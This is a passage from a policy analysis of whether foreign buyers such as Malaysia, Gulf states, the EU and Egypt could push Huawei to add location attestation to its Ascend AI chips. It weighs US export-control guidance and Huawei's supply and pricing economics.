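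With so much at stake, a government that bought Ascend chips would have good reason to show Washington that they were under control. But the stakes are also a reason not to buy the chips at all. Malaysia could protect an industry worth far more than the sovereign cloud by choosing American chips for the cloud too.

A smuggling case then made Malaysia's position more difficult. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reported on a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and signed agreements against resale. These documents did not stop the rack from reaching Shanghai, and the serial numbers were useful only after someone had found it. If the chips had sent regular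 location reports, the supplier could have noticed when the reports stopped or began to come from farther away.

Malaysia's trade minister responded by asking Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records. A deputy minister told parliament that the government had directed all local data centres using advanced chips of five nanometres or below to follow the BIS rule. These sizes are labels for generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The Ascend 910C is made on a 7-nanometre process, so the directive, read literally, does not cover it.

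That matters because a national ministry would have much more influence over Huawei than a single data centre would. Malaysia could have responded to the smuggling case by requiring location reports from every AI accelerator in the country, including any Ascend chips. Instead, it asked for paperwork on American chips. Under the current directive, an operator that switched from Nvidia to the 910C would have less to document.

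### Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore

Nvidia reportedly paused server shipments to Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore as well. Thailand was one of the countries where Huawei reportedly offered small batches of the 910B. As in the Emirates, the offer shows that Huawei wanted to sell, but a Thai operator that cannot get Nvidia servers for six months might now take it more seriously. Indonesian operators have the same reason to consider Huawei, but they will not demand governance features unless they also want to keep American business.

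In Singapore, much of the pressure comes from suspicion about intermediaries. International reports claimed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had operated Nvidia chips at YTL's Johor site on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. YTL called the reports "completely untrue". Whether or not they are true, American suppliers now have reason to ask Singaporean customers who ultimately uses their Nvidia chips, but those questions don't cover Huawei's Ascend chips.

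### Europe

European buyers have made the largest public commitment to American chips. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of them for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to make exports easier once the requirements were in place.

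This offers access in return for safeguards, much like the bargain that the argument depends on. But the $40 billion is only an intention, and private companies would place many of the orders. The effect on Huawei would depend on how the EU wrote the requirements. Huawei would have a published standard to build to, and a large market that required it, if the rules covered every AI accelerator in a European data centre, but Huawei's Ascend chips would be exempt if the rules covered only American chips.

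Another EU policy makes the first outcome unlikely to help Huawei. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to let the EU restrict equipment from high-risk suppliers in 18 critical sectors. Once the EU had published its list of suppliers, mobile operators would have three years to remove key components. The proposal named no company, but the Commission said in 2023 that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms manufacturer, posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

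Such a rule would restrict chips by origin, so attestation could not satisfy it. Some European buyers, including those in non-EU countries, would fall outside the rule and might still value attestation. But in 2026 a Huawei product manager would worry more about losing the European market altogether than about adding features for the customers who remained.

European governments that want to depend less on the United States also have more acceptable options than Chinese vendors, including the European chipmakers that CSIS expected to gain from distrust of American tracking. Washington would not have the same objections to a European chip as to a Chinese one, although few of the alternatives can yet match Nvidia's performance.

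### Egypt

In Egypt, by contrast, Huawei wanted to build an AI data centre for the government and the Trump administration was working on a counterbid, The Business Times reported in September 2026.

Egypt has close relations with Washington, but it lacks a data-centre industry on Malaysia's scale that runs on American chips. Buying Ascend chips would put less American computing at risk, so Egypt would have less reason to pay for proof that Washington might accept. It could use Huawei's bid to get a better price from the Americans, or an American bid to get a better price from Huawei. An American counterbid may even make safeguards less important, since each side has a reason to attach fewer conditions than the other.

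The comparison suggests that the buyers most likely to choose Huawei often have the least need to satisfy a US partner. Buyers that depend on American chips have more need for proof, but they also risk more by buying from Huawei. The argument that buyers could push Huawei to make verifiable chips therefore applies only to those that need the United States enough to reassure it, but not so much that they would drop Huawei. Malaysia's sovereign cloud may fit this description, and a plausible guess is that only a handful of other projects do.

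### Buyers who want no foreign reports

Some buyers may prefer chips that are not verifiable, contrary to the argument's assumption. A government that builds a sovereign cloud is trying to reduce foreign influence over its computing. Malaysia has said that its cloud should keep classified information and personal data from being exposed to foreign laws. Such a buyer could see a chip that sends reports abroad as defective, and might prefer a Huawei chip because it has no reporting function.

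The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warned in March, as Nvidia has, that the bill could damage trust in American chips. The association's members would have to build the required features and deal with customers' complaints, so they have an interest in opposing the bill. CSIS makes the same point more independently, recalling that European and Asian companies responded to the Clipper chip by selling alternatives on the basis of privacy and sovereignty. Huawei could do the same with AI chips.

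The timing doesn't fit a simple version of this claim. Malaysia was already talking about Ascend chips in May 2025, the month senators introduced the Chip Security Act, and it returned to the idea in September 2026, when the US had no general requirement for chips to report their location. Buyers may have been worried about future tracking, but the reported reasons for the cloud were control over national data and less reliance on foreign technology. The November licence requirement is a more obvious push towards Huawei, because it can stop operators from getting Nvidia chips at all, while a chip that reports its location is still usable.

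Supporters of verification can argue that it would allow more exports. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipments to every non-American buyer in Malaysia, including honest operators, because the rule treats the whole country as a diversion risk. If Washington could verify each chip's location, it could in principle approve the honest operators and refuse the others. CSIS proposes a voluntary arrangement that would give companies easier access to American technology if they agree to verification. A buyer might accept some monitoring in return for a reliable supply.

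The reply is plausible, but Washington would have to reward verification with easier access. The United States gave the Emirates easier access because of a military partnership, large investments and a system of export controls. BIS's July rule does not mention location verification or attestation, so a Malaysian operator that installed location checks would still need a licence. CSIS also points out that location is only part of the problem, since a chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

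### Reports to the owner or to a foreign government

Whether verification conflicts with sovereignty depends largely on who receives the chip's reports. The owner of a data centre can send an attestation to a verifier in the same building, without involving the manufacturer or the US government. A sovereign buyer could therefore object strongly to a chip that contacts a foreign server and still want one that reports to its own staff.

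Suppose a Malaysian ministry buys 3,000 Ascend chips. Every hour, each server sends a signed report to a verifier that the ministry controls. The report identifies the server's chips and the firmware they are running, so the ministry can see if a chip has disappeared or a contractor has installed unapproved software. Once a month, the ministry passes a set of these reports, without any customer data, to its US partner. If the partner receives reports for only 2,900 chips, it can ask what happened to the other 100. The partner has no connection to the data centre and can't switch anything off.

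This arrangement has another advantage for a cloud that holds classified information. CSIS notes that many data centres operate behind firewalls or are deliberately cut off from the internet, so their chips would have difficulty contacting servers abroad. A verifier inside the isolated network would still work, and an official could carry the reports out on a disk.

The ministry might also want such reports for its own purposes. A government that worries about American law reaching its data should worry about Chinese law too. It might want to check after a maintenance visit that Huawei's engineers had not changed the firmware, although a report that the firmware is a genuine Huawei version would not show that the version is harmless. This demand would be more durable than demand created by American pressure, because it would continue even if the US government lost interest.

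The US partner would get weaker evidence than the ministry. The ministry could withhold reports, although a missing batch would be suspicious. Location is a bigger problem, because a check based on response times shows only that a chip is close to a particular server, and if the ministry controls the server, it could move both together. The partner would want at least one server it trusted near the site. The ministry might accept a neutral operator, such as a regional body or a company from a third country, more easily than an American one.

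Having governance features report to the owner could therefore make them acceptable to some sovereign buyers, but less convincing to Washington. This may still be the easiest version for a Chinese vendor to sell. Huawei could describe it as a way for customers to control their own machines, without mentioning the United States.

### What a buyer would have to request

The best evidence of demand would be a tender requiring a Chinese vendor to provide attestation, because a vendor can put a price on a written requirement. The published accounts of Malaysia's project cover where the data will be located, whose law will apply and who will control the infrastructure, but they do not describe such a tender. The Malaysian regulator also says that American companies would have to meet technical and security requirements, but does not list them.

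A useful tender would require each accelerator to have its own secret key and each server to sign a report of the firmware it was running. It would also require that the buyer be able to check these reports without contacting Huawei, and pass them to a third party that could check them again. A buyer concerned only with its own security could leave out the third-party check, so including it would be the clearest sign that the buyer had a US partner in mind.

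## Whether a verifiable Chinese chip would satisfy an American partner

Even if Huawei accepted every item in such a tender, and a ministry could give its US partner a correct report on each Ascend chip, the partner might still object to the chips. That depends on which of two kinds of condition the partner applies.

A safeguard requirement concerns what can be verified about a system, regardless of who made it, while an origin requirement concerns only who made it. A partner that rejected a Huawei server was applying a safeguard requirement if perfect evidence of the server's location, software and users would change its decision. It was applying an origin requirement if it would accept the server only after the Huawei chips were replaced with American ones.

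A partner can also require both American chips and proof of where they are. A Huawei chip fails the first requirement, so better proof of its location would not help. Buyers can therefore push Huawei towards verifiable chips only where the partner requires safeguards but does not insist on American chips. Published US policy on Ascend chips and the known Gulf deals suggest that such partners are rare.

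### The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025) warned companies that using advanced Chinese AI chips risks violating US export controls, and named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone who knows that export rules have been broken in connection with an item from buying, using, storing, financing, transporting or servicing it without permission.

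BIS applies the prohibition to Ascend chips in four steps:

1. US export rules probably cover the chips, even though a Chinese company designed them, because the designer used American software or the foundry used equipment derived from American technology.
2. Huawei therefore probably needed a US licence to send the design files to the foundry, and the foundry needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List could also have required a licence.
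3. Unless they had those licences, somebody probably broke the rules while designing or making the chips.
4. Anyone who has read the guidance now knows this.

The last step relies on a broad definition of knowledge. As Lichtenbaum explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), being aware of a high probability of a violation is enough. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, compares the guidance to a list of aircraft that BIS began publishing in 2022. The aircraft had apparently flown into Russia in breach of US controls, and once BIS listed them, any company that serviced one risked violating the controls itself. An airline could not clear a listed aircraft by showing excellent maintenance records.

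Attestation has the same limitation. It can show that a chip is genuine and which firmware it is running today, but the alleged breach happened before the buyer received the chip. BIS tells buyers to ask the supplier whether the US authorised the transfer of both the production technology and the finished chip. If Huawei had such an authorisation, it could show it to customers without using attestation.

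Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concludes that the guidance applies to everyone, American or not, and that none of the usual licence exceptions applies, so a user needs a separate waiver. The possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. The law firm adds that BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US security interests even if the company has broken no US law. A data centre that buys nothing from America might ignore these risks, but one waiting for Nvidia servers could lose its business.

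Lichtenbaum notes that a related provision also prohibits negotiations to facilitate the banned dealings. An operator that negotiated with Huawei over the attestation features of a future Ascend order could arguably be in breach before buying any chips. This complicates the argument that buyers could get governance features by bargaining for them.

The one exception is that BIS will not act against someone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to find out what it can do. A laboratory could probably use this exception to examine one chip's security features, but an operator could not use it to run a data centre.

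The prohibition technically covers only unlicensed production, so a Chinese chip made with BIS's permission would be lawful to use. But BIS applies its presumption to every sufficiently powerful chip from a company headquartered in China, which for a buyer has almost the same effect as an origin requirement.

### Whether the guidance still applies

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance. The Commerce Department later dropped the words "anywhere in the world", quoted in Fortune (2025), from the accompanying announcement. The guidance was always more cautious than the announcement about whether a violation had occurred, referring to risk and high probability, but it was no narrower geographically and was addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad". The softer announcement therefore gives a Malaysian buyer little protection.

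Later events also suggest that the warning is still in force. The Business Times cited it in September 2026 as an obstacle to Malaysia's plan to buy the 910C. BIS claims authority over Ascend chips under a rule that extends US controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule kept that rule's worldwide scope.

The guidance almost certainly covers the 950 series, though it does not name it. BIS calls its list illustrative and applies the same presumption to any Chinese-designed chip that meets the performance limits in category 3A090 of the US control list. The 950 is more advanced than the 910C, which BIS already presumes to exceed those limits. The guidance also covers chips from Cambricon, Alibaba or Biren that meet the limits. The law firms Crowell & Moring and Freshfields both read the guidance as covering more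 than the three chips it names.

A vendor could try to avoid General Prohibition 10 by selling a weaker chip. The buyer would then need more chips for the same work, and the prohibition would still apply if the buyer knew of some other violation in the chip's production. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, a careful lawyer would not assume that a slower Ascend chip was legally safe.

BIS officials have interpreted the guidance even more broadly in meetings with industry. According to Lichtenbaum, they said a company could be liable for supplying any part that a third party would build into a server containing one of these chips. They also said updating software on such a server could count as servicing the chip, if the software supports the chip's use. He questions the legal basis for this, since a company that supplies a power unit is arguably not using or servicing the processor beside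 it. He still advises American companies to find out whether their customers may have such chips. An operator's American suppliers therefore have reason to ask about its Ascend chips, and they may stop doing business with it if it answers truthfully.

### What Gulf companies promised

G42 had used Huawei servers and other data-centre equipment before it became one of Washington's preferred partners. In November 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said publicly that the company made sure no sensitive information leaked from its data centres. The following month he announced that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reported that American officials feared China was using its relationship with G42 for espionage. Xiao's assurance about data protection was not enough to let G42 keep its Chinese suppliers.

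Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement between the two companies on security and compliance, drawn up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. ThePrint, an Indian news site, relayed a New York Times report that the deal also required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Washington and Microsoft apparently wanted the Chinese technology removed in addition to safeguards for the American technology.

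Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, openly acknowledged the second aim. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, reported that he called the deal a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) adds that G42 sold its Chinese investments as well as dismantling its Chinese hardware. Its investment arm had held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Owning those shares could not leak data from a server, so Washington seems to have been concerned about G42's relationship with China as a whole.

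G42's case is an imperfect test, because Xiao's assurance was only a statement and nobody had offered Washington Huawei equipment that could produce reports for an outside verifier. Such reports might have changed the outcome. However, the agreement seems to have excluded Chinese equipment in general, with no exemption for equipment that passed a security test.

The Saudi company HUMAIN made a similar promise. In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said it had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that", he told Bloomberg (*Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025). When Washington authorised Blackwell chips for HUMAIN three weeks later, the public statement mentioned only security and reporting, so a vendor could not have learned from it that the company had also ruled out Huawei.

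Amin's promise covers only HUMAIN. It does not bind the Saudi Data & AI Authority, which was reportedly considering Huawei chips a few months earlier. But it rules out the Saudi buyer that would have had the best reason to want verifiable Ascend chips, because HUMAIN has the most American computing to protect.

Gulf operators accept hardware checks on American chips. G42 says its compliance framework is designed to verify the location and physical control of regulated hardware and to show regulators how it is used. Advanced American chips will run in a secure environment that G42 developed under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments. G42 does not make clear how much of the evidence comes from the chips themselves. Still, a safeguard requirement can lead a buyer to build a verification system, as it did for G42. The framework applies to American chips because G42 promised to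 protect them.

### Four data centres

The value of an Ascend chip's attestation also depends on what else the operator has. In the four cases below, the reports are assumed to be accurate. Whether outsiders could believe them is a separate problem.

An Egyptian ministry that runs only Ascend chips and buys no American computing might want reports for its own security. But no American partner is asking for them, so the ministry adds none of the pressure that the argument relies on. US penalties also threaten it less. Outsiders would have few other sources of information about such a site, so they would learn the most from its reports, but the ministry has the least reason to send any.

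**A site with both American and Chinese chips.** Suppose an operator in Johor has 2,000 Nvidia chips and 1,000 Ascend chips in one building. Its American supplier can get the information it wants about the Nvidia chips only from the machines that contain them and the operator's customer records.

Reports from the Ascend chips could help if the supplier feared that someone would copy an American model from the Nvidia machines onto the Ascend ones. A list of the software running on every Ascend server would make such copying harder to hide. Keeping the two groups of machines on separate networks would be a simpler way to address the same fear. Neither measure would solve the legal problem created by the presence of the Ascend chips. The operator might also use one program to assign work to all 3,000 chips. On BIS's broad reading, an American company that updated the parts of that program supporting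 the Ascend chips could be servicing those chips.

**One owner with separate sites for American and Chinese chips.** Moving the Ascend chips to another building, with no network link, removes most of the technical risk to the American chips. A partner that cared only about safeguards would probably accept proof of the separation without needing reports from the Ascend site. A partner with an origin requirement might still object. HUMAIN's promise covered the company's purchases wherever it installed the equipment. If BIS took away an owner's export privileges for using Ascend chips in one city, the loss would also affect its Nvidia site in another. Putting the Ascend chips in a separate subsidiary might reduce that risk, but BIS could still put the parent on the Entity List.

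Attestation could be essential for a site that uses Chinese chips and wants to host an American model. Without it, the American developer would have no technical reason to trust the Ascend servers with its model weights. The end of the export control on weights removes one legal obstacle to this arrangement.

General Prohibition 10 would still be an obstacle, because a developer that ran its model on Ascend chips would probably be "using" them, and one that only adapted its software for the site's owner might be "servicing" them. BIS can also punish an American company much more easily than a foreign ministry. If the developer has already published its model's weights, the operator can download them without asking, so the developer has no chance to demand attestation. The developer of a closed model would need attestation, but attestation alone would not satisfy it. If BIS gave permission,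 this kind of site would be the most likely to create real demand for verifiable Ascend chips.

### A verified site that Washington cannot prevent

The best argument for the second premise is that Washington may not always be able to keep Ascend chips out. If Malaysia installed 3,000 of them despite the warnings, American officials would have to choose between a site that sent them reports and one that didn't, and they might reasonably prefer the first. BIS could permit such a site through the waivers it already grants from General Prohibition 10. Traditionally, a company that discovered it had exported something illegally would report this and wait for a waiver before dealing with the item again. BIS could grant a waiver to a foreign operator on condition that its Ascend chips produced regular attestations.

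The US government has accepted conditions instead of bans in other cases. The November rule allows BIS to license even large rentals of American computing power to Chinese companies, case by case. If the administration is willing to consider those rentals, it could also consider letting a Malaysian ministry run Chinese chips under supervision.

This argument has two problems. The first is that if Washington can threaten an operator's supply of American chips to get reports, it can usually use the same threat to demand that the operator not buy Huawei chips at all. A conditional waiver makes sense only for the few buyers, perhaps including Malaysia, that would agree to provide reports but refuse to give up Huawei chips.

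The second problem is that Washington has less to gain from verifying a Chinese chip than an American one. Location checks on Nvidia chips are meant to catch smuggling to China, which is not a concern for Ascend chips because Huawei already sells most of its output there. American officials might want to know whether a foreign site was training a dangerous model or helping a hostile military, but a location report would give them little evidence of either. They also have a commercial objection that verification would not resolve. The Business Times describes a broad effort to get other countries to use American AI hardware, so that China does not dominate AI data centres as it did telecommunications. A verified Huawei data centre would still be a lost sale, and could lead to more lost sales if verification makes Huawei more attractive to other buyers. The American offers in Malaysia and Egypt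 fit this effort better than a waiver would.

A conditional waiver therefore seems unlikely before a major buyer has installed Ascend chips. It becomes more plausible afterwards, because the alternative is to punish a friendly government for something it has already done.

An amendment to the May 2025 guidance would be the clearest sign of a change. BIS could add an exception, alongside the one for technical analysis, that promises not to act against users of Chinese chips that meet a published attestation standard and report to an approved verifier. It would also have to permit negotiations over such chips and say whether American companies could supply and service the site. Huawei would then know what to build, and an operator could include the standard in a tender.

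Other official acts would be weaker evidence. Removing the 910C from the list would make it easier to sell but would not reward Huawei for making it verifiable. If BIS simply took no action against a Malaysian purchase, Nvidia's lawyers could not be sure that BIS would ignore the next one. A confidential waiver for one site might satisfy that site's partner, but other buyers and vendors would not know why it was granted.

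## What foreign sales are worth to Chinese chipmakers

Even if BIS published such a standard, Huawei would build to it only if it wanted foreign sales enough. At the end of 2026, Huawei apparently has Chinese customers for every current Ascend chip it can make, so an export order raises its profit only if the foreign buyer pays more than a Chinese one would. A small premium might cover the cost of adding a firmware feature, but probably not the cost of redesigning the hardware.

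### Huawei's sales efforts abroad

In 2025, Huawei offered 910B chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand. The quantities were "in the low thousands", and none of the offers had led to a final deal by July, when Advisor Perspectives carried a report on them. Potential buyers in the Emirates, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had shown no interest. Huawei was not ready to export the better 910C, because it had too few and wanted to sell them to Chinese companies that could not get the best American chips.

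Huawei offered foreigners remote access to 910Cs instead, through a system in China called CloudMatrix 384. Foreign customers could try the hardware, and Huawei could pass the capacity to a Chinese customer when a rental ended. But remote access puts no chips in the customer's country to verify. A Thai company might want attestation to check which software was handling its data in China, but a US partner would learn nothing from that about a data centre in Thailand.

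By June 2026 Huawei was studying whether to run its latest Ascend chips in its Latin American cloud services, according to Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America. Chen gave no timeline and said the 950 family was still in the early stages of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei would own and run the chips and rent them to customers. A customer could still ask for attestation, but Huawei would be both vendor and operator, so a US partner would have less independent evidence than it would from a Malaysian ministry's data centre.

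Two of Huawei's rotating chairmen gave different impressions of its foreign plans at the company's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. Wang Tao said Huawei would "offer the world a new option", according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Eric Xu told reporters that Huawei could not even satisfy demand in China and so had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way". He also said it supplied limited volumes to some countries where demand was particularly strong. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* went further than Xu did, interpreting his remarks to mean that Huawei would offer its new chips only in China.

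Xu did not name the countries. The Taiwanese writer 田 describes the exports in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* as very small quantities of test products for a few countries in urgent need. If that is right, Huawei's foreign customers may have samples rather than working data centres.

Malaysia was evaluating the 910C that same month, but the chip had already sold out in China, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). To fill a Malaysian order, Huawei would probably have to make a Chinese customer wait.

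### Supply, prices and demand in China

Huawei's current output of Ascend chips is hard to estimate. The American official's estimate of 200,000 was for 2025, and it left out 2.9 million unfinished 910B dies (the pieces of silicon that go into chips) that Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In September 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems to more than 370 customers, according to reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Each system combines hundreds of chips. At an assumed average of 300 per system, Huawei would have shipped about 300,000 chips, but the period is unstated, so yearly output can't be calculated from this total.

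The evidence on demand is better. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. That is more than 50 times the 3,000 chips once planned for Malaysia. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training models on the 950DT in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. He said Ascend's share of the Chinese market should now be larger than Nvidia's, but gave no data.

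Prices have risen quickly. Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* gave these figures for September 2026, all from unnamed sources:

| Accelerator card | Price at the start of 2026 (yuan) | Price in September 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 | more than 110,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 | more than 80,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | not yet on sale | more than 250,000 |

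Reports differ on how fast the 950DT's price rose. Mint reported an increase of 20% to 50% over two months, depending on the contract, while Bloomberg reported 60%. The German article *Huawei-Aktie* says Bloomberg's figure covers three months, which may explain much of the difference. It converts 250,000 yuan to about $37,300 and says the 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200.

Not all of the increase is profit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. The United States tightened its controls on exporting this memory to China in December 2024. Since then, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought it on the grey market, typically for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Memory is a large share of the cost of making an AI card, so Huawei's margin may have grown much less than its prices. Huawei says the 950 series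 uses memory it designed itself, but has not said where or how it makes the memory.

The November rule on remote access then increased demand in China again. In December, The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reported that all three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year and was considering moving up to half of that budget. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, more than four times the budget for Malaysia's sovereign cloud.

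The three companies had not decided how much spending to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Huawei would not get all of that money. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, but one source expected Huawei to remain Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2027.

The November rule therefore both strengthens and weakens the argument. It gives Malaysian operators who cannot get Nvidia servers a reason to consider Ascend chips, but it also sends Chinese companies back to Huawei with money they had meant to spend on Nvidia. A data centre in Johor that has lost its Chinese tenants may now have to compete with them for Ascend chips.

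Huawei cannot easily make more chips to serve both groups. Tom's Hardware blames SMIC, which has been unable to increase production on its 7- and 6-nanometre-class processes. According to 田, Xu said that memory chips and optical modules, which carry data between machines, were also in very short supply. More output from SMIC might therefore not be enough.

### What one export order would earn

The value of an export order depends on whether Huawei has chips to spare. If it does, the order brings in money that Huawei would not otherwise have earned:

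gain = quantity × (export price − production cost)

If Huawei is already selling everything it can make, each exported chip is one that it can't sell in China:

gain = quantity × (export price − home price)

Production cost drops out of the second formula because Huawei pays it wherever it sells the chip.

The budget for Malaysia's sovereign cloud, which The Business Times put at $494 million in September 2026, gives an upper bound for a single order. The chip order would be smaller, since the project will also need buildings, networking and software. At the Chinese price of a 910C, about $16,400, the whole budget would buy about 30,100 chips. The 3,000 chips in the earlier Malaysian plan would cost about $49 million.

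The calculation also needs some numbers that are not public. These are assumptions, not estimates from Huawei:

- Making a 910C costs $10,000.
- A foreign buyer pays the Chinese price, or 10% more or less.
- A firmware feature, such as location verification with a few trusted servers, costs $5 million.
- A hardware redesign with protection against tampering costs $100 million.

The firmware figure is in line with the CSIS estimates for Nvidia. The hardware figure is a guess. CNAS estimated how long such work would take, but not what it would cost Huawei.

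| Situation | Gain from an order worth $494 million | Gain from an order of 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity, export at the Chinese price | $193 million | $19 million |
| Full capacity, export at 10% above the Chinese price | $45 million | $5 million |
| Full capacity, export at the Chinese price | 0 | 0 |
| Full capacity, export at 10% below the Chinese price | −$55 million | −$5 million |

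If Huawei had spare capacity, the largest possible Malaysian order would pay for either the firmware or the hardware redesign, and the order of 3,000 chips would pay only for the firmware. If Huawei were at full capacity, neither order would pay for the hardware redesign. Huawei seems to be at full capacity now, at least for the 910C and the 950DT.

Whether foreign buyers would pay more or less than Chinese ones depends mostly on whether they can buy from Nvidia. Chinese customers pay high prices for Ascend chips partly because the United States restricts what else they can buy. A Saudi company with an American licence has a better alternative, so it would probably want a large discount on a 950DT priced the same as a B200. Huawei's large systems also do much less work per unit of electricity, according to Tom's Hardware, which makes them more expensive to run. A Malaysian operator that cannot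 get a licence might pay a premium, and so might a government that badly wants a supplier outside US control.

Slow public procurement could also make an export order expensive for Huawei. Suppose a ministry had agreed on a price for 3,000 950DTs just before the 60% increase. It would have paid about 156,000 yuan per card, and Huawei could soon have sold each one in China for 250,000. By keeping to the contract, Huawei would have given up about 280 million yuan ($42 million).

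The shortage also weakens the buyer's bargaining position. A customer can usually demand extra features because the vendor wants the order. But when Chinese companies are waiting for the same chips, a foreign ministry has to persuade Huawei to sell to it at all, and Huawei can refuse to sell anything but the standard product.

The figures in the table also assume that Huawei wins the order because of the feature. If Malaysia would have bought the chips anyway, the feature earns Huawei nothing. If the feature raises the chance of winning the largest possible Malaysian order from 30% to 40%, and Huawei has spare capacity, the expected gain is a tenth of $193 million, or about $19 million. That would pay for the firmware feature but is much less than the assumed cost of the hardware. The actual increase may be smaller than ten percentage points, because a verified Ascend chip would currently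 do little to satisfy Washington.

The buyer could solve part of this problem simply by paying for the feature separately. The assumed $5 million cost of firmware is about 1% of Malaysia's budget, and a ministry that cared about verification could reasonably spend that much. Huawei would then lose nothing by adding the feature, even at full capacity, provided it was willing to export the chips. A $100 million hardware redesign would take a fifth of the budget, which is much harder to justify for a single project.

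Adding hardware features would also compete with other work for engineers' time. Huawei has brought the launch of the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and plans a new generation every year. If work on tamper protection started in January 2027 and took as long as CNAS estimated for leading firms, it would finish between mid-2028 and early 2031. The 970, due in 2028, would be the first chip that could plausibly include it. Buyers who want chips in 2027 can only ask for features that firmware or the surrounding server can provide.

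A delayed launch could cost more than the engineering. At 250,000 yuan each, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips are worth about $6 billion. Assuming Huawei's cost of capital is 10% a year, a security feature that delayed sales of that size by one month would cost it up to $50 million through the delay. That is about as much as Huawei would earn from a 10% premium on the whole Malaysian budget.

### Why Huawei might sell abroad at a loss

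Huawei exports some chips even though it cannot meet demand in China, so immediate profit is probably not its only reason for exporting them. In 2025, people familiar with its plans said it wanted to introduce its technology to foreign markets while it increased production. Some Trump administration officials worried that Huawei would use small orders to lock in customers, then ship much larger volumes.

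Software is one way a first order could lead to later ones. Developers program Ascend chips through Huawei's CANN software, much as they program Nvidia chips through CUDA. Once a company has adapted its models to CANN and trained its staff to use it, buying from Huawei again is cheaper and easier than switching suppliers. The first order might therefore be worth much more to Huawei than the profit on it.

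Suppose Huawei sells 3,000 chips at 10% below the Chinese price and loses $5 million. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the customer and its neighbours later buy 50,000 more, when Huawei has spare capacity and earns $6,400 on each. The expected later profit is:

0.2 × 50,000 × $6,400 = $64 million

All of these numbers except the 3,000 chips are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a foothold could easily justify a $5 million firmware feature. To justify the $100 million redesign as well, the chance of the later orders would have to be at least about a third. A company looking for its first important foreign customer may also accept unusual conditions that it would refuse once it had many.

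Foreign sales could also bring prestige. If Malaysia's government chose Ascend chips over American ones, Huawei could cite that choice to persuade other governments to buy them. Huawei also leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, so a sale that lost money might still earn it political credit.

But Huawei can spread its software without sending chips abroad. Tom's Hardware suggests that it offer academics and researchers cloud access to its chips, which would make CANN more familiar. The CloudMatrix offers and the possible Latin American service both fit this approach. Renting also lets Huawei take capacity back when demand rises in China, which it couldn't do with chips sold to a ministry.

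Older chips may be a partial exception to the shortage. If Chinese customers no longer want 910Bs and Huawei can't use its remaining 910B dies in other products, it loses little by exporting the chips, and the formula for spare capacity applies to them even while newer chips are sold out. However, Huawei can't add new hardware features to these dies because they have already been made.

### Smaller Chinese vendors

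A smaller company might be easier to persuade. An order of 3,000 chips is tiny for Huawei but could matter a lot to a company with a few large customers. Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese designer of AI chips, has doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units, according to Mint. ByteDance also plans to spend more on its own chips. If those work well, its outside suppliers could lose some orders, and foreign customers would give them some protection.

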